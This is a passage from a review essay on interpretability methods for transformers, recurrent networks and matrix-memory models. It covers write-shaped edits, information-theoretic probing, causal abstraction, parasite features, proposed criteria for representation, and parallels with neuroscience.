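$G$ is the product of the gates between the write and the read, and $u_{\text{tok}}$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose an item has the key side (1, 0) and the value side (3, 1), and there are two gates of 0.9 between the write and the read, so $G = 0.81$. If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and the token's row is (1, 0), the predicted change is $0.81 \times 0.8 \times 3$, or about 1.9.

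The preprint states the write rule with the key first, but it writes its items as $v_i w_i^\top$, and its appendix reads the memory as $S_t q_t$, which is correct only if the value comes first. The formula makes sense if $w_i$ is the key side, which the query has to match, and $v_i$ is the value side, which goes to the output.

Young reports that the formula fits the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98 and has no fitted parameters. But according to the appendix, Young fitted $G$ by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, item and output token, so the close fit may show little more than that larger edits have proportionally larger effects. In a harder test, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given token's logit and wrote it at one position. The logit moved the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured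 sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.162. For Mamba-2 and the 4B Qwen model, the formula did worse than predicting the average change every time.

Larger edits can still control the output. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. Words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, compared with a third without the edit. Words that started much lower never appeared, and the same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. The directions came from the model's output weights, not from the dictionary, so the result is not evidence for the learned items. It shows that the memory can influence the output, as does steering Mamba and RWKV through their states.

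### Should an edit have the shape of a write?

*WriteSAE* is based on a more general idea, that an intervention should have the same shape as what the network writes. Such an edit is less likely to put the network in a state it could never reach, which is the usual worry about setting activations to zero. The idea also applies to transformers. They too write one key and one value per token, so the corresponding edit replaces one entry in the KV cache.

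The random items had the right shape but did more damage than deletion. One learned item was harmless at its usual small weight, but when Young enlarged it to the size of a normal write, it caused 13 times as much divergence as deletion. A realistic edit therefore needs the right shape and also a key, a value and a size that the head might produce.

Edits that do something other than add an outer product are not always harmful either. In *SANE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compress extreme values throughout RWKV-7's matrices. With mild compression, the model did as well as before on 11 short mathematical benchmarks. But they had fine-tuned it with the compression in place, so it could adapt, unlike a model given a one-off experimental edit.

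### Replacing a write without knowing what it means

Someone can run the replacement test without knowing what a write stands for, just as they can replace a page in a book with a photocopy without being able to read it. At best, the test shows that an item can do part of what a write does, which bears on Harding's use criterion. It doesn't identify the information the write carries or what would make it wrong.

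Young suggests what a few items contain based on where they are active. For example, one responds to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to parts of newly introduced names. The interventions that might confirm these labels gave mixed results. Removing one item's contribution lowered the log-probability of the token it promotes most, "space", by a median of 0.116 nats. But the model was typically far from producing that token, whose median rank was 68,485th before the edit and 77,444th after.

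In Qwen3.5-4B, Young amplified items that are most active at the ends of sentences, and line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random items did not reduce them. This connects the items to text layout, but amplifying items for sentence endings could just as plausibly have increased line breaks. A similar attempt with items for proper nouns in another layer did not change the share of capitalised words.

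Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's swap of names in Mamba's state is a better example of such a test, because they knew what they were exchanging. A matrix memory would allow a more specific version. Suppose a text says that Ann's code is red and Tom's is blue. If one write stores "red" under a key for Ann, replacing its value with the one for "green" should change the answer about Ann's code and leave Tom's alone. Replacing its key with one for Eve should instead make the model answer "red" when asked about Eve's code. If both predictions held, we would know both that the model uses the write and what it represents.

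A failure would be harder to interpret. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes that a Gated DeltaNet layer also keeps a short convolution history, which affects what it writes and reads, so the pair might enter the matrix a token later than expected. Hybrid models also have attention caches. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026), a model read an invented patient's ward code. After all its recurrent matrices were set to zero, the model still gave the code's first token a probability of 0.881, because its convolution history and attention cache were intact.

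## Does a test that allows any encoding still show anything?

A sufficiently flexible test succeeds on almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. Researchers might still want a test that can learn whatever code a network uses, because linear tools found no separate tokens in the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, although those networks could repeat the tokens. Such a test also seems fairer to unfamiliar architectures, because nobody has to guess beforehand how they store information.

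### Probes without limits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech, and an activation $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower limit on it:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the right answer. A better probe makes this term smaller, which brings the limit closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. Others had preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of reading off something the network had computed. If the goal is to measure mutual information, there is no difference between the two.

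Pimentel and colleagues point out that the same reasoning makes probing look nearly pointless. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different vectors, they can't contain less either, because the sentence could be recovered from the vectors. In that case, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text. The same is true of a BERT with random weights, if it also gives different sentences different vectors.

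Comparing BERT with a baseline doesn't solve this. Pimentel and colleagues tested how much more information BERT's vectors provide than the word alone. They found an advantage for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more information about grammatical relations between words. They say such comparisons measure how much context helps to identify a part of speech, which is a fact about language rather than BERT.

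Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong goal. A system that gave every sentence its own serial number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT, but the numbers would be far less useful. They measure usable information instead:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is a chosen family of probes, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average surprise any probe in the family can achieve when predicting $T$ from $R$. Computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a file makes its topic easier to identify.

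The choice of $\mathcal V$ then becomes a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. For example, in the single-number memory that stores three symbols at different scales, an unrestricted probe can always read the second symbol, but a simple threshold can't. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test what a network does, not just what a probe can learn. The most developed theory of such tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues use to define when a network implements an algorithm.

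Their main example is a task from research on children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first computes whether the objects match in the first pair ($B_1$) and in the second pair ($B_2$), then answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

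Suppose the input is two identical diamonds and two identical smiling faces. $B_1$ and $B_2$ both have the value "same", so the algorithm answers yes. If we replace the value of $B_1$ with "different", the value it has for a diamond and a square, the algorithm answers no. A network implements the algorithm if the corresponding changes to its activations always produce the algorithm's answers.

An alignment map $\phi$ determines which changes correspond. It is an invertible function that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which belong to $B_1$ and some to $B_2$. To change $B_1$, an experimenter copies coordinates from a source run into a base run, as in the subspace tests on the GRUs, but with $\phi$ in place of the rotation:

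$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Here $m$ picks out the coordinates that belong to $B_1$. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Some translation is necessary. In a network trained on this task, earlier experiments found no groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but found both after a rotation. Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows how translation can go too far. A small circuit computes $D_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $D_2$ (the final answer) directly from the four objects, without ever computing whether the second pair matches. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ together determine $B_2$, which is "same" if they agree and "different" if they don't. The map from $(D_1, D_2)$ to $(B_1, B_2)$ is invertible, and with it the circuit implements the algorithm perfectly.

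To see why, let 1 stand for "same" or "yes" and 0 for "different" or "no". If both pairs match, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 1. We now set $B_1$ to 0 and leave $B_2$ at 1, so the answer should be "no". The map translates these values back to $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 0$, and the circuit outputs $D_2$. The output is correct only because the map has already set $D_2$ to the right answer.

It is also hard to say what in this circuit would represent the match between two objects. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an operation on the circuit would have to represent it, because no simple set of activation values can. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that an algorithm and a network can agree under every matched intervention even when we don't know where the network represents each variable.

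### Why any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen in nearly every network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
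- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold and $\phi$ can be any invertible function, the network implements every algorithm that solves the task. "Implements" here means that the network matches the algorithm under all interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

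The proof constructs the map $\phi$ to give each input a different value in every coordinate, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Each coordinate by itself then identifies the entire input, so the coordinate for $B_1$ determines whether the first pair matches, even if the network never computed this.

Suppose an experimenter takes the $B_1$ coordinate from input 7 and the other coordinates from input 12. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ maps it to. The combination identifies both inputs, so we know what the algorithm would output with $B_1$ from input 7 and $B_2$ from input 12. If that output is no, we let $\phi^{-1}$ return an unused activation that makes the network output no. We can't run out of these, because any activation that clearly produces an output lies in a whole region of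 activations that produce the same output, while there are only countably many possible swaps. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The network contributes very little to this match. It keeps the inputs apart and can produce each answer, and the map supplies everything else. With such maps, an experimenter would find that almost any network meets Harding's criteria of information and use for almost any intermediate step. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, though, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

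The second assumption may not hold equally well for all architectures. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly represents every input differently, if we consider the vectors at every token and ignore rounding. A transformer adds new vectors as the text grows, but a recurrent state has a fixed size. On a real computer, that state can take only finitely many values, so some long texts must end in the same state. The theorem would therefore not cover a test on the final state alone if the texts are long enough. This doesn't make recurrent networks easier to interpret, and the difference hardly matters for short inputs.

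### Can anyone learn these maps?

Sutter and colleagues first tested a network with three layers of 16 units on the same-or-different task. With linear maps, the score fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that $B_1$ and $B_2$ were harder to find there. With non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks, the score was almost perfect in all three layers. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

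In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to do the same task using different algorithms. The task compares three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. The first network was trained to check the middle pair together with each of the others and then combine the results. The second was trained to check the middle pair once and separately check whether either of the others matches. With linear maps, the correct algorithm fitted the first network's second layer perfectly, while the other scored about 75%. For the second network, the correct algorithm again fitted perfectly, and the other scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly, so the test no longer showed which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

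The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical text was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the two people appear in the same order in both sentences, then uses this to choose a name. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task.

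Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. A match with a simple map therefore seems to be some evidence of what a model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

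Some searches failed. One algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The activations seemed to contain the object's identity, so the maps apparently weren't powerful enough. The search also failed on one of five retrained copies of the largest Pythia model, even though that copy had learned the task. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard it was to learn the necessary maps, which fits these exceptions better than the main results.

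### An old argument about computation

Philosophers raised this problem before it became a practical one for neural networks. A rock passes through a long series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If we can pair these states with the states of a computer program however we like, the rock counts as running the program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used arguments of this kind against the idea that a simple pairing is enough for a system to carry out a computation.

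David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must correspond to the parts of the computation, and the causal relations among them must match too. This excludes most pairings for the rock, because a pairing must fit both what the rock did and what it would have done if one of its parts had been in a different state.

Causal abstraction has the same requirements, since it tests the effect of changing one variable while leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. They still accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map makes the two match. Such a map gives us control over the network, which they consider a large part of what causal explanations provide. But they deny that every implementation explains how a network succeeds.

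Being able to control a network's output through a map is weak evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, because the map may do all of the computation. Someone who solves a sum in their head and types the result into a calculator controls what it displays, but the calculator has not done the sum.

### Simpler maps

The proof needs a map that can send each swap to a different, freely chosen activation. Linear maps can't do this, so restricting $\phi$ to linear functions blocks the proof. But then the small GRUs fail the test again. The restriction favours networks with linear codes, and therefore any architecture that tends to produce them.

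Linear maps can also find representations that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit $g$, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose another number, $n$, controls the verb, which is "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" then gives $(g, n) = (-1, -1)$, and "the woman" gives $(1, -1)$.

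An experimenter could use the linear map $\phi(g, n) = (g,\ n - g)$ to test whether its first coordinate, gender, controls the verb. The map turns "the man" into $(-1, 0)$. Replacing the first coordinate with that of "the woman" gives $(1, 0)$, which translates back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$. The model now continues "the man" with "are". The experimenter could conclude that gender determines the model's verb, although no part of the model reads $g$.

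It wouldn't help to allow only swaps that produce activations the model reaches in normal use. This rule would block the theorem's proof, which relies on activations that no input produces. But the gender map would still pass, because "the women" would produce $(1, 1)$.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs are separated widely enough. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

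Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations were enough to find parasites in pretrained models. These maps add a linear function of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map appeared to find a more believable variable that rotations had missed: whether the model has to carry a one when adding. For example, the last digits of 27 and 64 sum to 11, so the model might represent a carry. Replacing this with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

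The model doesn't seem to rely on what the map found. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The map was also suspicious because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be aligned for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which is a genuine feature.

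This check also has an architectural bias. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use them. Some models compensate more than others. Ouro, for example, rebuilds a deleted concept in its next loop, so a genuine representation there could look like a parasite. The definition of a parasite also requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues state only informally. Grammar can tell us whether gender and English verbs are independent, but in a less familiar case we would already have to know a good deal about how the model works.

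### Charging for complexity

We could allow complex maps but penalize them for their complexity. Voita and Titov did something like this for probes by counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels it predicts. The Pythia results suggest that a similar penalty would separate trained models from untrained ones, because the trained models needed simpler maps.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for its complexity. If a linear map scores 80% and a four-layer map scores 99%, we have no principled way to decide whether the improvement justifies three more layers. The title of Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper refers to this dilemma.

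How complex we judge an encoding to be also depends on which operations we count as simple. A decoder that works in steps can easily read the small GRUs' code, while a small network that has to produce the whole sequence at once almost always fails. The code therefore counts as very complex if we measure complexity by the size of the feed-forward network needed to read it, but not if we measure it by the length of a program with loops.

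An experimenter who limits how much a map can magnify would again be favouring codes that use direction over codes that use size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't make any vector longer. Applying such a limit to $\phi$ and its inverse would exclude the gender map above. It would also make information stored at a small scale harder to recover, since reading it reliably requires magnification.

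### New inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could include people from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the maps, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly, and linear ones did reasonably well.

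This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to keep non-linear maps, because it separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't without assuming a linear code. A likely reason is that a map can exploit the common way a trained model handles names, but has to learn every name separately when an untrained model gives each one an arbitrary code. However, the experiment covers only one task and one layer of one transformer, and nobody has reported the same comparison for a recurrent network.

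Geiger and colleagues also make generalisation central to their answer to the theorem. We usually want to explain how a network solves a task so that we can predict what it will do next. If a child really compares the relations within two pairs, we expect the child to succeed with arrows as well as faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which locating a variable with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

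Requiring a map to generalise won't remove every false match, however. The gender map should work as well on "king" and "queen" as on "man" and "woman", provided the model separates gender in the same way for all of them. Sutter and colleagues also tested their parasites on held-out examples, and they still worked. Testing on new inputs will catch a map that has memorised a list, but not one that joins two real directions the network itself never joins.

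Requiring success on new inputs doesn't obviously favour any architecture, since experimenters can give the same new inputs to every network. But the form of the map can still introduce a bias. Suppose we train a map on GRUs that repeat sequences of up to six tokens and test it on sequences of nine. A map that removes layers in a loop could continue for three more steps. A feed-forward map with a fixed number of outputs could not, and its failure would reflect a limit of the map rather than of the GRU.

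### What the network's own readers can decode

The remaining reply is to take the limits on a map or probe from the network itself. Hewitt and colleagues mention earlier work that defined a family of probes using the network's own weights. Only information that computations with those weights can extract would then count.

This gives sensible results on the cases above. No part of the imagined language model reads the gender unit, so the model doesn't represent gender for the purpose of choosing verbs. The circuit that computes $D_1$ and $D_2$ takes its answer from $D_2$ alone, so no part of it reads whether the second pair matches. The later layers of an untrained Pythia model don't turn the order of the names into the right answer. The small GRUs, in contrast, remove their own layers one at a time, so what they store counts as a representation even though a linear probe can't find it.

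The permitted computations would differ between networks because their readers differ. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that the right restrictions on maps may differ markedly between kinds of system.

Using different probes for different networks makes amounts of information harder to compare. One bit that an attention head can read in a single step isn't obviously equivalent to one bit that a GRU needs five steps to extract. The result also depends on how much of the network we count as the reader. If we count only the next layer, we will miss information that the network unpacks later. If we count everything that follows, the reader may be powerful enough to compute the property itself, and we again have to ask whether a probe has found an answer or computed it.

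## What would a criterion that favours no architecture have to satisfy?

Limiting probes to what a network's own later computations can extract solves one problem, but the experiments reveal several others. Taken together, the experiments suggest nine requirements. None of the accounts above states all nine, and someone who weighs the experiments differently might add or drop one.

### Where each requirement comes from

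A criterion should identify vehicles without referring to specific components. Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for function vectors in attention heads, so for Mamba they had to count a whole layer as one head. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying a vehicle through an operation on the network. In the matching-pairs task, the operation for "these two shapes match" should change nothing when the shapes match and change the answer when they don't. We can apply this test to any network whose activity we can edit.

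The criterion should also assess a representation's format by whether the parts of the network that read it can use it. Otherwise it would rule out formats such as the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small GRUs.

Researchers should fix the permitted maps in advance and test them on untrained networks too. Sutter and colleagues perfectly aligned an algorithm with untrained language models. In a smaller, trained network, their scores rose when they enlarged the map or gave each variable more coordinates, so a researcher who adjusts these settings until the alignment succeeds learns little about the network.

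Interventions should have the same shape as the network's own writes, because other edits may create a state that no input could produce. That shape depends on the architecture. According to Young, Gated DeltaNet writes one outer product per token and RWKV-7 writes a combination of two. This requirement rests mainly on caution and has the weakest support of the nine, because the wrong shape did almost no extra harm when Young tested it in Gated DeltaNet. Replacing writes across all 16 heads of a layer raised perplexity by 0.82% with items built from two outer products, compared with 0.76% with items built from one.

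Before concluding that a network doesn't use a state, researchers should check whether the network has a second copy of the information in it. Mamba-2 kept answering correctly after Wang and Reid deleted directions from its recurrent state, and Ouro rebuilt a deleted concept in later loops. Without the edit, either network may normally use what was deleted.

Researchers also need a way to determine what a representation stands for independently of the network. Mohan and colleagues improved Mamba's performance by amplifying some of its components, but they couldn't tell from this what any component stood for. The same problem arises with animals. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls its attempts to catch prey. Researchers still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving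 objects". The belief-state experiments avoided much of this difficulty because the process that generated the data determined in advance what a good predictor should track.

A criterion must allow for the network to make errors, so it can't require an algorithm that fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that does the matching task correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception written into it would fit the network perfectly, and by that standard the network would never be wrong. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

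Differences between architectures mean little until researchers compare them with differences between seeds. Much of the mismatch between Pythia's features and Mamba's also appeared between two Pythia models. Few of Young's dictionary items recurred after retraining, but the numbers of items that did and didn't resemble single writes varied by only 4–12%. A comparison between architectures could therefore use such counts, but not individual items.

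Finally, the test must be able to produce an informative negative result. When Csordás and colleagues found no separate subspaces in their smallest GRUs, that result was informative because the search had worked in other small networks. Without such a check, a negative result may only mean that the method is too weak to find what is there.

### Scoring four candidates

Any candidate can meet the requirements about second copies and seeds, because they concern how researchers run an experiment. The table covers the other seven.

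| Requirement | Linear decoding plus intervention | Decoding relative to the reader | Causal abstraction with restricted maps | Structural or predicted geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no components | Yes, but accepts only directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the network's own readers | No | Yes | Only if they determine the restriction | No |
| Fixes maps in advance, with an untrained control | Yes, if researchers run the control | Partly, since the extent of the reader is open | Yes, if researchers run the control | Yes, if researchers run the control |
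| Edits in the shape of writes | Not required | Not required | Not required | Involves no edits |
| Fixes content independently | Yes, through labels | Yes, through labels | Yes, through the algorithm | Yes, if calculated from the data |
| Allows for error | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an approximate match is enough | Yes, by degrees |
| Can answer "no" | Only about linear codes | Yes, about the reader tested | Only about the maps tested | Yes, with a threshold set in advance |

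Linear decoding plus intervention is the usual method. It is easy to repeat on an untrained network, and the labels specify what content is being tested for. However, it gives the wrong answer for the small GRUs. It can also give false positives, as when a linear map made an unused gender unit appear to control a verb.

Causal abstraction has the advantage of making its assumptions explicit, because Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a stated class of maps. The definition doesn't specify which class to choose. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to predict behaviour on new inputs only if its vehicles are native to the way the system works. To find out which vehicles are native, we would have to study what the network's own computations use.

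A structural account looks for a match between two systems of classification. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, state the condition formally. Suppose we sort a network's states by which side of a boundary they fall on, and sort sentences into singular and plural. Let $f^\vee$ take each sentence $b$ to the state it produces, and let $f^\wedge$ take each side of the boundary to a grammatical number. The two classifications match if, for every sentence $b$ and every side $a$,

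$$f^\vee(b) \text{ is of type } a \iff b \text{ is of type } f^\wedge(a)$$

In other words, a sentence produces a state on the plural side exactly when it is plural. The condition doesn't refer to components and allows any kind of boundary. Since a perfect match would leave no room for error, Mamak and Miłkowski also define a graded version, in which the condition has to hold only for some sentences and some types. Almost any network would meet that, including an untrained one, so the criterion has to depend on how close the match is. They also require that a mechanism that represents be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources agree. None of the experiments on language models above tested for this.

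A geometric criterion also needs untrained networks as a baseline. *When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) discusses a study by Chen and Bonner that looked for dimensions of activity shared by many networks. The dimensions shared by trained networks tended to predict human brain activity well, and those shared by untrained networks also predicted it, though less well. Some of the agreement between networks may therefore come from operations built into their designs. The belief-state experiments of Riechers and colleagues passed this control, but they still relied on a regression that is not part of the network.

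Decoding relative to the reader does best overall. Its main problem is deciding what counts as the reader. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as the process that receives it and performs the task in question. The user could be part of a system, the whole system or even an outsider. For example, a bird that pretends to be injured is an outsider using a predator's representation of it as easy prey. An explanation of how a network works needs a reader inside the network, so researchers can report the smallest later part that can extract the property. For a token in the middle of a GRU's onion, that part includes the steps that first remove the larger layers.

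A network may not use a property just because a later part of it can decode that property, so the best candidate criterion combines decoding by the network itself with an intervention. Under this criterion, a state represents a property for a task if two conditions hold. First, a specified later part of the network, with its trained weights, must be able to extract the property from the state. Second, when researchers change the state to stand for a different value of the property, the output must change to fit that value, including on new inputs. The researchers choose the property and the permitted edits beforehand, and they run the same procedure on a network that should fail.

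### Three systems

The table applies this combined criterion to three cases.

| | Number directions in BERT | Tokens in a 64-unit GRU | One learned item in Qwen3.5-0.8B's matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed content | Whether the subject is plural | Which symbol was at a given position | A guess based on where the item is active |
| Reader | The layers after layer 8 | The GRU's own later steps | Later queries to the same matrix |
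| Effect of the edit | Correct verb choices fall from 91.7% to 15.4% | 87% of edits give the expected sequence | Less damage than deletion at 92.4% of positions |
| Other copies | At other words in the sentence | None once the input has ended | Possibly in the attention caches and convolutions |
| Verdict | Represents number for choosing the verb | Represents the symbols for repeating them | Not shown |

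The result for BERT is the same as under the usual linear test. Hao and Linzen found the directions with a classifier and did not train the edit to change the verb. This reduces the risk of a parasite feature, because the same directions that separate the inputs also change the output.

The combined criterion accepts the GRU's onion representation, which linear tests miss, because the network decodes it with its own weights. Differences between random seeds don't explain the result, since Csordás and colleagues trained five networks of this size and their success rate had a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points.

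The GRU result still lacks a good negative control. Csordás and colleagues trained their edit to produce the expected output, and it succeeded at least 83% of the time in networks of every size. An untrained GRU would be too easy a control, because it can't repeat sequences. A better one might be a GRU trained to output the same symbols in alphabetical order. That task doesn't require storing each symbol's original position, so the scale of the edit shouldn't have to depend on position.

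The learned item fails mainly on content, because Young had no independent way to establish what the write meant. The full set of matrices in Qwen3.5-2B does better, because Fu and colleagues knew which rule they were swapping in. By the combined criterion, their result is good evidence that the memory as a whole represents the rule.

"Not shown" describes the current evidence about single items, which better experiments could change. It doesn't imply that matrix memories lack representations of individual facts.

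### How neuroscientists sort the evidence

Neuroscientists have debated similar questions for decades without assuming a transformer, so their standards offer a useful comparison. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence along four dimensions. Three of them describe how a neural response $r$ relates to the feature of interest $s$ and to other features $n$:

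$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of the variation in the feature that the response captures. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Invariance is high if other features explain little of the variation in the response that remains after accounting for the feature. Functionality is whether the brain uses the response as information about the feature, and testing it properly requires an intervention.

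Pohl and colleagues' main example is a brain response that might represent the ripeness of an apple. If the experimenters use only apples that turn red as they ripen, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding apples that stay green when ripe separates the two. Pohl and colleagues also describe a second brain area that receives spillover activity from the first but plays no part in judging ripeness. Its activity would carry information about ripeness and even predict whether the person eats the apple, but it would not be functional. An unused copy of information in a neural network could mislead a researcher in the same way.

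We can apply these measures to the small network with two units that chooses between "bark" and "barks". Unit A receives only the last noun, and its sensitivity and specificity to the subject's number are both 0.53. Its invariance to the last noun is 0, because that noun explains all the variation left in A once we know the subject's number. If we hold the last noun fixed, A carries no information about the subject. These measures therefore favour the last noun as A's content, as Yetman's conditions do. Unit B, which holds the number of dogs, has a sensitivity of 1 to whether the subject is plural. Its specificity is about 0.56 if two, three and four dogs are equally common, because B also varies with the exact count. But B isn't functional, because nothing in the network reads it.

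Pohl and colleagues show how the dimensions apply to three well-known cases:

- **Orientation in the visual cortex.** Single neurons also respond to contrast, but researchers can decode the orientation of a pattern from a whole population whatever the contrast. In monkeys, single neurons predicted the reported orientation better than chance even when the image contained no oriented signal.
- **Number in the parietal cortex.** Inactivating number-sensitive neurons stopped monkeys from responding to the number of items. Invariance is disputed, because in some studies the response also depended on the items' size. The area may represent a mixture of number and size, at least when the task doesn't involve number.
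- **Place in the hippocampus.** Place cells are active when an animal is at a particular location. When experimenters stimulated cells for a location associated with reward, the animal behaved as if it were there, although it was somewhere else.

The place-cell experiment comes close to meeting the combined criterion. The experimenters knew which location the cells stood for, created a false state and saw the behaviour that fits it. To determine what a state represents, researchers also have to test the proposed property against others that usually accompany it. The nine requirements leave this implicit, but the debate about number illustrates it.

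The information measures need care in artificial networks. Brain recordings are noisy and cover only some of the neurons, so sensitivity varies between areas. An artificial network usually computes its activations without noise, so by the argument Pimentel and colleagues made about BERT, every layer may have a sensitivity of 1 to every property of the input, even before training. Specificity would then be tiny, because every input would produce a different activation. With a million equally likely inputs, the entropy of a layer is about 20 bits, so its specificity to a property that half the inputs share is only about 0.05. The measures are more useful when researchers apply them only to the part of an activation that a reader uses.

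Neuroscience has not solved the problem of the reader either. Pohl and colleagues distinguish two uses of a decoder. One is to estimate how much information a response carries, and a flexible decoder is best for this. The other is to model how the brain reads the response. For this, researchers often use only linear decoders, assuming that a single neuron or layer could do the same. The preference for linear codes therefore has a rationale outside research on transformers.

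Pohl and colleagues do not intend the framework as a definition of representation, and it does not set a pass mark. They say strong evidence comes from combining studies, since few studies address all four dimensions.

### Does one criterion suit every purpose?

Pluralists would object to looking for a single criterion. Baker and colleagues hold that different research projects need different concepts of representation, and they say that even they might not agree on one. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which concept they had in mind when they thought of representations: information, usable information or information in use. The answers varied, and some visitors used a less demanding concept in their publications than in their own thinking, but nobody did the reverse.

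A strict criterion excludes things that matter for some purposes. Baker and colleagues mention someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it. The memory has little effect on how the person responds to the language now, but it may become useful as they learn more. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task may also care about information that the network doesn't use yet.

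Williams and colleagues make a similar case about how researchers divide a network into parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's choices. That would be a problem if every network had one true set of features, but Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume this. A division that helps us control a model's output may not be the best one for detecting deception.

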